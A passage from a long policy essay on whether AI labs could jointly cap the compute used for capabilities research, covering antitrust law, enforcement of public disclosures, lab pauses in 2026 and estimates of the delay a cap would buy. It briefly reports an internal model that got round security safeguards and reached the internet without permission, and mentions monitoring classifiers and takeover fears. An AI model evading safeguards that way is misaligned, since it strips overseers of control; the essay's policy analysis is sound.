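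The plaintiffs in *Buist*, by contrast, say a slowdown reduces the value of a paid subscription, which makes sense if people pay partly for a product that keeps improving. Competition law protects competition on innovation as well as price. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they accepted a consent decree that barred them from holding back such research together. A compute cap would likewise be an agreement about how much research to do, though for nearly the opposite reason.

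Under the rule of reason, this argument would help the labs only if the extra service depended on the agreement. A plaintiff would point out that any lab could use more of its chips to serve customers without an agreement. The labs would have to reply that none of them would risk doing so alone, and that admission would help prove the agreement. They would also have to persuade a judge to weigh cheaper service this year against weaker models next year. If the worst forecasts are right, the main benefit of delay is a lower chance of catastrophe, but after *Professional Engineers* the labs might not be able to count that benefit.

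So the argument probably helps a lab more in getting its case heard under the rule of reason than in winning it. A lab acting alone doesn't need the argument, because there is no agreement for a court to weigh.

### What the agencies and Congress might allow

American companies have had no general federal guidelines on working with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the ones they had issued in 2000. The agencies opened an inquiry into replacing them on 23 February 2026 and later extended the comment deadline to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for a safe harbour for AI safety and security work. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, proposed a general safe harbour for competitors with a combined market share of up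 to 20 percent, or up to 25 percent for joint research. The leading labs' combined share would almost certainly exceed both limits.

The administration has been skeptical of a special exemption. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He feared they wanted to shut out new competitors. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion. Because he had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, he may be more open to general guidance than to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

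Some members of Congress have been more receptive. On 23 July, two senators and two representatives, split evenly between the parties, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who helped to develop the proposal, explains that it would let companies share information, help one another and coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI. They could do so only to address one of six kinds of risk, which include a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, and self-improving AI that creates one of the other listed risks.

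A company would have to notify the Justice Department before taking part in a coordinated delay. If someone sued, the company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and solely to address the risk. The department could still ask a court to stop the conduct. A joint compute cap might qualify as a delay in development. Labs would find it easier to volunteer for one if they expected to earn more by moving chips to customers, but they could then struggle to prove that addressing the risk was their only purpose.

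Senators also tried to do the same through the annual defence policy bill. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. The plaintiffs in *Buist* say that no exemption had become law by September. That month Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

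| Route | What labs would get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the law on joint research ventures, as Felstead proposes | The rule of reason, and ordinary instead of treble damages | The current law excludes agreements that limit output |
| The July bill | A defence for coordinated delays | The labs must prove good faith and an exclusive purpose |
| New agency guidelines | An indication of what the agencies would leave alone | Customers and states could still sue |
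| A Justice Department business review letter | The department's view of one specific plan | Customers and states could still sue, and a review often takes months |

Legislation would offer the most protection, but it could take too long. Just Security cites cybersecurity as a precedent. The antitrust agencies issued a reassuring statement about information sharing in April 2014, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. That gap is longer than the year of delay that Larsen and Dean hope to gain from a compute cap.

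A law that required every lab to slow down would remove most of the antitrust problem, since obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy. Encouragement from officials wouldn't do the same. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and accepted their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary, so it probably wouldn't protect a joint slowdown either.

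Many antitrust specialists would rather rely on existing law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports what a group of experts said when asked whether coordinated slowing needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but several wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another voted for guidance because, under existing principles alone, agencies and courts might start excusing harm to competition for the sake of safety, and then for other social goals. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks labs have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Joint testing and shared incident reports would fit within existing law more easily than a cap on research.

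### The European Union

European law applies to American labs if their conduct affects competition in the EU, and in some ways it is less favourable to a slowdown. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bars agreements that limit "technical development" as well as production. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems for cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies could clean the exhaust better than the law required, and had assured one another that they wouldn't compete to do so.

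Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination than an agreement. The commission accepts that a truly public announcement by one company usually isn't collusion, but it has warned that a series of announcements in which competitors respond to one another could be. It investigated container shipping lines that published planned price increases weeks ahead without committing to them. In 2016 the lines promised to treat any prices they announced as binding maximums and to announce them no more than 31 days in advance. A lab that followed this model would announce a definite cut shortly before making it, rather than proposing a target to see who matched it.

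Companies can defend an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. The commission has a general exemption for joint research, but agreements to limit output normally fall outside it. A lab could try to argue that slower and safer development is a form of progress, but it would have to make that case about research it had agreed not to do.

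### Who could enforce a public statement?

Rivals would trust a lab's disclosures more if the lab could face legal penalties for lying. American law offers some ways to punish false statements, but most are meant to protect customers and investors.

The FTC can act against statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It has enforced voluntary promises before. Facebook settled charges that it had broken its own privacy promises, and when the FTC concluded that it had violated the resulting order, the company agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion. Customers can also sue under state law. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* describes a suit over the amount of usage Anthropic advertised in its top subscriptions. A federal magistrate judge in California called the advertising "plausibly misleading" and allowed part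 of the suit to proceed. Those subscribers were paying for usage, whereas a customer who complained about a false research share would first have to show that anyone chose a chatbot because of it.

California's SB 53, the first place Larsen and Dean suggest for compute reports, fits the problem better. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they comply with their own safety frameworks. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company that spends billions of dollars on compute.

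Investors have stronger remedies. Under the federal rule against securities fraud, they can sue over a false statement if the company made it knowingly or recklessly, the subject was important to investors, and they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring its own case without proving that anyone lost money. These rules also cover sales of shares in private companies, but a listed company has far more shareholders who could sue. A false figure for compute share could plausibly matter to investors, since the share affects both current revenue and future products.

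The wording of the statement also affects whether investors can sue over it. "We use 20%" is either true or false on the day the lab publishes it. "We will cut to 15%" is a forecast, and a 1995 law protects listed companies from private suits over most forecasts if they include meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. A lab that gave such warnings and later changed its mind would probably owe investors nothing. The conditional promise would be even weaker, since the lab could say that its rivals hadn't cut enough. The plain report of current use, which is the safest of the three under antitrust law, is therefore also the easiest to punish if it is false.

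A deceived rival would have the most trouble recovering anything. Suppose a lab reports 20 percent, secretly uses 35 percent and overtakes a rival that held back because it believed the report. The rival might sue for false advertising, but it would have to show that the report counted as advertising and that the rival suffered the kind of commercial harm the law covers. It could hardly sue for breach of contract, because the labs avoided making one.

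## What have labs done so far?

In July 2023 OpenAI made an unusually specific promise about compute. It pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by that date, spread over four years, to a new "superalignment" team, set up to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team's leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team.

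When Leike left, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

It was hard to say exactly when OpenAI had broken the promise, because the company hadn't settled what the promise meant. According to Fortune's sources, it could have meant a fifth of the compute every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little for three years and most of it in the last. OpenAI had also promised a share of only the compute it already had in 2023. If its compute then tripled every year, which is the rate Josh You estimates for its spending, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 7 percent of the total after one year and 2 percent after two. After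 three years, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving safety research less than 1 percent of its compute.

OpenAI published neither its total compute nor the team's allocation, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only because staff talked about it. The broad categories in Larsen and Dean's reports would have helped, even though they don't break out individual teams. If a report had shown that all non-capabilities research took 4 percent of OpenAI's compute in late 2023, for example, readers would have known that the superalignment team wasn't getting 20 percent.

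### Promises and exits

Other voluntary commitments have a mixed record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration. The average company earned just over half the available points, and OpenAI came first with 83 percent. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

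The scores measure what companies had disclosed, so a zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it had good security but hadn't disclosed it. The difference matters a lot for judging the risk of theft, but less for a deal that depends on disclosure.

Most of those commitments required little of the labs compared with a promise to stop building a product. Labs have also made promises of that kind in their safety policies, but two labs have since loosened theirs. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

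In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others carried on. It also blamed a political climate that had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution, according to Quartz, which cited a Bloomberg report. TIME reported that the new policy promised a delay only if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

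Both changes make a lab's restraint depend on its competitors, much as in the repeated game. But a strategy in that game needs a clear trigger, so that rivals know which actions will end the cooperation. A lab that decides for itself whether it is leading, or whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, can justify almost any choice afterwards.

### An offer in June

On 4 June 2026, four months after dropping its own pause commitment, Anthropic called for a way for labs and governments to slow AI development together. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote that it would be good for the world to have this option. Clark told CNN that developing AI was like driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake.

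Anthropic ruled out stopping alone because it thought this would change which lab was ahead without starting the wider public discussion that was needed. It said it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did. According to Quartz, several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check the others. Clark and Favaro thought checking would be hard, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous".

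An American rival couldn't have met those conditions alone. Even if OpenAI had halved its research compute the next day and published audited accounts, Anthropic could have pointed out that nobody had checked the labs in China. Anthropic also didn't say what evidence it would accept. Its only firm commitment was to organise talks with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies, and to publish the results.

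### OpenAI stops some training

OpenAI was the first to hold back work on its own models. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. On 7 August it said it was pausing some work on Astra, an unreleased model, because of what Astra might be able to do in cyberattacks. The company gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

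OpenAI had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued so that staff could study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), a significant number of other workloads connected with Astra or cybersecurity also stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

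Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI paused any development over safety, so the two weeks probably include the pause that Altman mentioned in July. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to Hugging Face. Its other reason for the pause was preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, and the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development until it had better safeguards.

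OpenAI's pause of some AI training is the best evidence so far that a lab will act on a commitment it wrote in advance, even at some disadvantage to itself. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI did not require other labs to match the pause. The pause was short, and by September OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

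OpenAI disclosed one number about compute. It now uses AI classifiers to watch its models' internal reasoning and tool use, and it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much hardware as the inference it watches. A lab that monitored 200,000 H100-equivalents of inference at that rate would need another 40,000 for the classifiers. This shifts compute towards safety, possibly by a large amount. But a rival that doesn't know how much inference OpenAI monitors can't tell whether the classifiers take 1 percent of OpenAI's compute or 10, or whether the chips came from research.

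### September: a plan and its reception

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collects several public warnings from inside the labs in early September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon. He believed the company was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

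These people were describing their own employers, and some of them lost something by speaking, but their statements didn't commit any company to slowing down. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies have long announced one position and paid lobbyists to pursue the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Mandatory audits would have made a company's statements easier for rivals to believe, though a company could sincerely want to slow down and still dislike a particular bill.

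Amodei's first essay on pacing followed that month. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his concern about the Hugging Face agents, which was less about the damage they did than about what a more capable group with similar motives could do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

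Amodei thought that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considered current models a far better subject, and thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent the time on alignment. That is roughly the shortest delay Larsen and Dean hope for, though Amodei is more optimistic about what people could do with it.

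The essay set out three steps. The first was to give embedded evaluators access to the company. Anthropic committed itself only to this step, which it could take without slowing down. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei specified that pacing didn't mean halting training.

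Altman replied within days. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman endorsed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and warned against letting a few organisations control powerful AI, but said that pacing didn't mean stopping innovation. Hassabis and Musk also backed the call. Like the leaders' earlier statements, these could have come from a lab that planned to race.

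OpenAI delayed training again in September, this time on its most powerful models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got round security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. As in the summer, OpenAI slowed down because of trouble with its own models. A rival watching for a response to Amodei's essay could easily have mistaken this delay for one, because it came at about the right time.

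### November: Anthropic slows down

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which proposed legislation and listed what Anthropic had already done. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

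Constantin (2026) lists the other measures in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at catching misuse, which has delayed some launches. In recent months it moved dozens of technical staff from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are now following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

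Anthropic's rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model to help improve the next one applies only to models that advance the frontier. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait may get longer. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it had crossed its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, so the rule applies to work that already matters to the company. But Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at improving the next one.

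Amodei wants much more from the industry as a whole, though he still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He proposes five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The wait he has in mind for the law is 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. The gap between the two waits is a fair measure of how much a lab in Anthropic's position thinks it can reasonably do alone.

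These steps were a bigger sacrifice than anything Anthropic had done before to slow itself down. Moving senior researchers is especially hard to fake, because they would know if their new jobs weren't real and could tell someone. The pretraining delay is harder to judge. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked how anyone could know whether it was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that somebody would blow the whistle on such a public deception. That is plausible, but a pause that suited the company's schedule wouldn't strictly be a lie.

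Outsiders could use compute figures to answer the question. Suppose the million-chip company from Larsen and Dean's example had set aside 100,000 H100-equivalents for pretraining, then delayed the pretraining for six weeks. If it used those chips for experiments on new algorithms instead, capabilities research would still take 64 percent of its compute. If it gave them to safety researchers, that share would fall to 54 percent, and non-capabilities research would rise from 4 percent to 14 percent. The company could truthfully announce a delay in either case. The first possibility is worth taking seriously because Epoch AI found that final training runs take only a small part of research compute at several labs.

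Anthropic's embedded evaluators might be able to find out, and Amodei says they have begun work. So far the public knows only the length of the delay and Amodei's account of its purpose.

### Did anyone follow?

Amodei hopes that rivals will copy good practices without any agreement, in what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

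If Amodei is right, a lab can influence its rivals through a labour market they all care about, without threatening to race. But the evidence is his own recollection, and adopting a popular safety practice is a smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up six weeks in a close race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead competitors about its importance. He also objects to the strategy as a whole. Amodei admits that it works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field, so other labs have to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Mowshowitz considers that a bad trade while the best available safety practice is still far from good enough.

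OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, later on the day of Amodei's announcement. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. They want those limits to change over time, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal as one for labs to agree on together.

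They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Labs can calculate it easily, and it tends to fall as models improve. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that the essay was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since a rule requiring proof of safeguards could stop a project. But the limit would evolve, and each lab would observe it only once the others had agreed to it, so it doesn't constrain OpenAI now. The essay also didn't match Anthropic's specific steps, since OpenAI announced no waiting period before its new models help to build their successors.

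Constantin notes that a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini model. Outsiders can't infer from this whether the company would be willing to slow down later. But a lab deciding whether to extend a delay would notice that a close competitor was getting large gains from the activity the lab had just restricted.

The table gives each lab's position in early December 2026. All five companies, or their parents, have also signed the White House accord.

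| Lab | What its leaders have said | What it has done alone to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would expect to slow if others verifiably did; wants speed limits in law | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks; 14-day wait; paused general releases; moved staff to safety |
| OpenAI | Wants shared standards and limits on superintelligence | Two-week pause in some training in summer; largest planned run on hold in August; further delay in September |
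| Google DeepMind | Hassabis backed Amodei's September call; the chief strategy officer signed the July letter | No announced slowdown |
| Meta | The chief scientist signed the July letter; Zuckerberg suggested moving compute to inference | No announced slowdown |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Musk backed Amodei's September call | No announced slowdown |

No lab appears to have published a breakdown of its compute by purpose or announced a cut in the share that goes to capabilities research. The closest thing to a breakdown is the spending reported in Anthropic's stock market filing. Zuckerberg's suggestion is the only statement in the table specifically about shifting compute.

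Labs have slowed parts of their work, but they haven't tried the arrangement that Larsen and Dean propose. OpenAI's pauses were responses to its own models, and Anthropic adopted its delay before any competitor had offered one in return. Neither company gave the other figures to respond to. Larsen and Dean published their design only in mid-November, so its absence from company reports doesn't mean much.

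It is also too early to say that nobody will match Anthropic, whose announcement was five days old on 5 December. The first test comes in January, when Anthropic must decide whether to start pretraining. By then it will know which models its competitors have released, but not how much of their compute went into building the next ones.

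## How much time would a compute shift buy?

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Larsen and Dean estimate that labs could delay the intelligence explosion by about a year by limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of their compute from January 2027. They call the figure rough, and it comes from their own group's forecasting work. A much simpler calculation gives a similar answer. The labs' total compute is growing so fast that limiting capabilities research to a fixed percentage of it can't hold them back for much more than a year.

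### The model behind the estimate

The AI Futures Project makes its projections with a simulation called the AI Futures Model. The model measures the capability of the best AI system by its "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. A lab can double its effective compute by training on twice as many chips or by finding a method that needs half as many. Methods improve through research, which uses compute for experiments, human labour and AI labour. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

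In the model, research effort depends more on compute than on coding labour. Ten times as much compute for experiments raises research effort about 2.5 times, a figure the group drew from interviews and surveys. A hundred times as much coding labour only about doubles it, and no amount of extra coding labour can raise it more than 15-fold. Once there are plenty of programmers, human or AI, they spend their time waiting for chips to test their ideas. This is why the group expects a compute cap to work even when AI writes all the code.

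A cap also shrinks training runs. In one set of simulations, a lab had to cut the compute for its experiments, automated researchers and final training runs tenfold, and the takeoff went about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is larger than the drop in research effort alone would cause, because a lab with less training compute needs better methods to reach the same capability, which take longer to find. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about how fast methods are improving today.

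Those simulations held the lab's compute constant after the cut, whereas a lab under Larsen and Dean's cap keeps adding chips.

The start date matters too. In August, the AI Futures Project found that starting earlier lengthens the wait for the Automated Coder but adds less time to the takeoff that follows. The Automated Coder, the group's main reference point, is the stage at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Group members' median forecasts for reaching it range from 2027 to 2030.

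Some older runs of the model show how large the difference can be. With the median settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, the Automated Coder arrived in 2030 and superintelligence 16 months later. Stopping all growth in research and training compute at the start of 2027 delayed the Automated Coder to 2039 and lengthened the takeoff to more than five years. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 instead delayed the Automated Coder by only about a year, to March 2031, though the takeoff still lasted four years. These delays don't apply to Larsen and Dean's proposal, because freezing compute growth is a much stronger measure than capping one share of compute.

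The August projections tested the minimum shares of compute for customers and published safety research, starting when companies reached the Automated Coder milestone. They assumed that useful results would leak from safety research, which effectively raised the compute left for capabilities from 5 percent to 10 percent. The paper plotted capability over time and concluded that most of the extra time from a constant share comes at fairly low levels of capability, which it described as a serious weakness.

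### A check by hand

Without pacing, the company in Larsen and Dean's example spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities. Cutting that share to 15 percent reduces the compute for capabilities research by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute triples every year, capabilities research is back to its original amount of compute after about 1.35 years. If the total doubles every year, this takes about 2.1 years.

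These recovery times are also upper limits on the delay. Suppose two labs have the same models and the same number of chips, and only one adopts the cap. If compute triples annually, the capped lab always has as much research compute as the other lab had 1.35 years earlier. It can never fall more than 1.35 years behind, however strongly progress depends on compute, because the labs started level and its other inputs are at least as good. Even halving the cap to 7.5 percent would raise this limit by less than eight months.

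How quickly the capped lab approaches the limit does depend on how much compute matters. A common assumption is that the speed of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so that four times the compute doubles the speed. A 4.4-fold cut then reduces the speed at first to 48 percent of what it would have been. Gan makes this assumption and derives a formula for how long a lab takes to reach a milestone:

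t = ln[1 + (e^(gT) − 1) / m] / g

Here T is the time the lab would need at full speed and t is the time it needs under the cap, so the delay is t − T. The lab's initial speed as a fraction of full speed is m, which is 0.48 in this case, and g is the rate at which compute growth accelerates research, which is 0.55 per year if compute triples annually. In Gan's own example, a lab halves its research share at the start of an 18-month takeoff while its compute doubles every six months. It finishes 4.1 months late, but would finish 7.5 months late if its compute didn't grow.

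The table applies the formula to the 15 percent cap. The figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Yearly growth in total compute | Time to regain the original research compute | Delay to a milestone 18 months away | Delay to a milestone 3 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.1 years | 13 months | 19 months |
| 3 times | 1.35 years | 10 months | 14 months |
| 4 times | 1.1 years | 9 months | 12 months |

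Josh You's spending estimates put OpenAI in the middle row now and Anthropic in the bottom one. But growth may slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will hesitate to commit hundreds of billions of dollars before they see returns, and that bigger projects take longer to build. The AI Futures Model also projects that growth in experiment compute will fall from about threefold a year to about twofold by 2030 if no one has built human-level AI by then. Slower growth would mean the same cap buys more time.

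The cap itself probably wouldn't slow the growth much at first. According to Gan, Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments that it makes well before it uses the chips. A lab that couldn't find customers for its freed capacity would eventually order less, but too late to matter within a year or two.

The estimated delay doesn't depend very much on the square root, which may be wrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If labour stays the same, a 4.4-fold cut in compute again roughly halves the speed, and an 18-month takeoff takes about 10 months longer when compute triples annually. Labour wouldn't stay the same once AI systems did most of the research, because they run on the capped chips too. If all the labour shrank along with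 the compute, the speed would at first fall by the full factor of 4.4, and the delay would be about 14 months. The sixfold slowdown in the AI Futures Model's simulations gives a delay of about 13 months.

So a year is a reasonable estimate for a cap that binds every important lab and works as intended. Changing the shares affects this estimate more than changing the exponent. The next table keeps the square root, the 18-month takeoff and threefold growth.

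| Case | Effective capabilities share, before and after | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Dean's cap | 66% to 15% | 10 months |
| The same cap at a lab that starts with half its compute on capabilities | 50% to 15% | 8 months |
| The same cap, with six more points hidden from the auditor | 66% to 21% | 8 months |
| The August minimum shares, with the assumed leakage | 66% to 10% | 14 months |
| The August minimum shares, with no leakage | 66% to 5% | 20 months |

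Leakage from safety research reduces the August plan's delay by about six months, or nearly a third. Larsen and Dean consider an audit error of six points achievable. If labs used all six points to cheat, the delay would shrink by a quarter.

The starting share is also uncertain. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27 to 38 percent of its compute spending, and cites a week in 2026 when safety work used about 6 percent of research compute. A starting share of 66 percent therefore looks realistic for Anthropic, but it is probably too high for OpenAI, which used only about half its compute for research in 2025.

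Labs could also prepare for a cap that begins on a known date. The AI Futures Project worried that companies facing a pause might generate large amounts of training data beforehand and use it later. Similarly, a lab could run its most compute-intensive experiments before a cap began and spend the following months on work that needs fewer chips. None of the figures above account for this.

### Estimates from outside the group

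Larsen and Dean's estimate, the August projections and the simulated tenfold cut all use versions of the same model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The people who built the model also favour pacing. This doesn't make the model wrong, but an outside estimate would be very useful.

Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University and has no part in the proposal. The delay formula is separate work with its own assumption about returns to compute, so it provides an independent check on how a cut in compute becomes a delay. But Gan takes the 18-month takeoff from an example in the August paper, along with the probabilities of catastrophe, so the formula doesn't check how long the takeoff would last.

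*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) addresses the question less directly. It uses a simple model of time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, in which better algorithms come from experiments that use compute. Because compute and time horizons have both grown at constant rates, the model implies that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons. The researchers tested one of its predictions by comparing Llama 3.1 models, which Meta trained with different amounts of compute.

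The result concerns slower growth, whereas a cap is a single drop followed by growth at the old rate. On this model, time horizons under a 15 percent cap would eventually lengthen as fast as before, but with a delay. That fits the hand calculation, in which a fixed share produces a delay with an upper limit. A deal that slowed chip purchases would gain more time every year it lasted. However, the model excludes by assumption an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is the event that Larsen and Dean want to delay.

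METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80 percent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli points out that a company has good reason to buy more chips when its researchers become more productive, and that these extra chips caused part of the acceleration. Accounting for them reduces AI's own share to less than half. If that is right, limits on research compute would hold back a good part of the acceleration that worries people. Under METR's original estimate, a compute cap would have less effect unless it also limited how much AI labour a company could run.

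Together, these writers' work makes a delay of roughly a year more credible, though none of them set out to test the 15 percent cap. The estimate could easily be wrong by several months in either direction, and by more if labs reach the intelligence explosion much sooner or later than the group expects.

### Early months and late ones

In the hand calculation with threefold growth, about two-thirds of the delay comes in the first half of the takeoff. The progress that would normally fill the first nine months takes about seven months longer, while that of the second nine months takes only three or four months longer. The capped lab starts at 48 percent of full speed. By the end of the takeoff, it has many more chips and moves at 77 percent of the speed the uncapped lab had at the same level of capability.

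Most people who have written about this, including the AI Futures Project, want more of the delay to come late in AI development than a constant cap would provide. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that time is more valuable to safety researchers near the end, when they have more powerful models to work with and a clearer idea of what dangerous ones look like. Gan's baseline puts three-quarters of the danger in the second half of capability development. A year's delay from a constant cap is therefore probably less useful than an extra year near the end.

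A cap that tightens over time would correct this. If labs' total compute tripled annually, they could hold research compute at the level that 15 percent provided in the first month only by lowering the cap to 5 percent after one year and to less than 2 percent after two. The labs would then stay slow throughout. But they would have to give up more with each reduction, just as the technology became more valuable, and voluntary restraint is already hardest to sustain late in the takeoff.

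Starting early also has advantages. Labs and auditors would learn to run the arrangement while mistakes would still do little harm, and they would set a precedent. The AI Futures Project warns that a plan to wait for the Automated Coder might never be carried out. It notes that governments can change their minds, and that companies might already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agreed that the Automated Coder had arrived. Slower progress also gives labs time to improve their security before they have the models that a foreign government would most want to steal.

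It is also unclear whether January 2027 is early. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, there will be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. He wants labs to pause further work on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Someone who accepted his estimate would think the first months of 2027 could be the most valuable.

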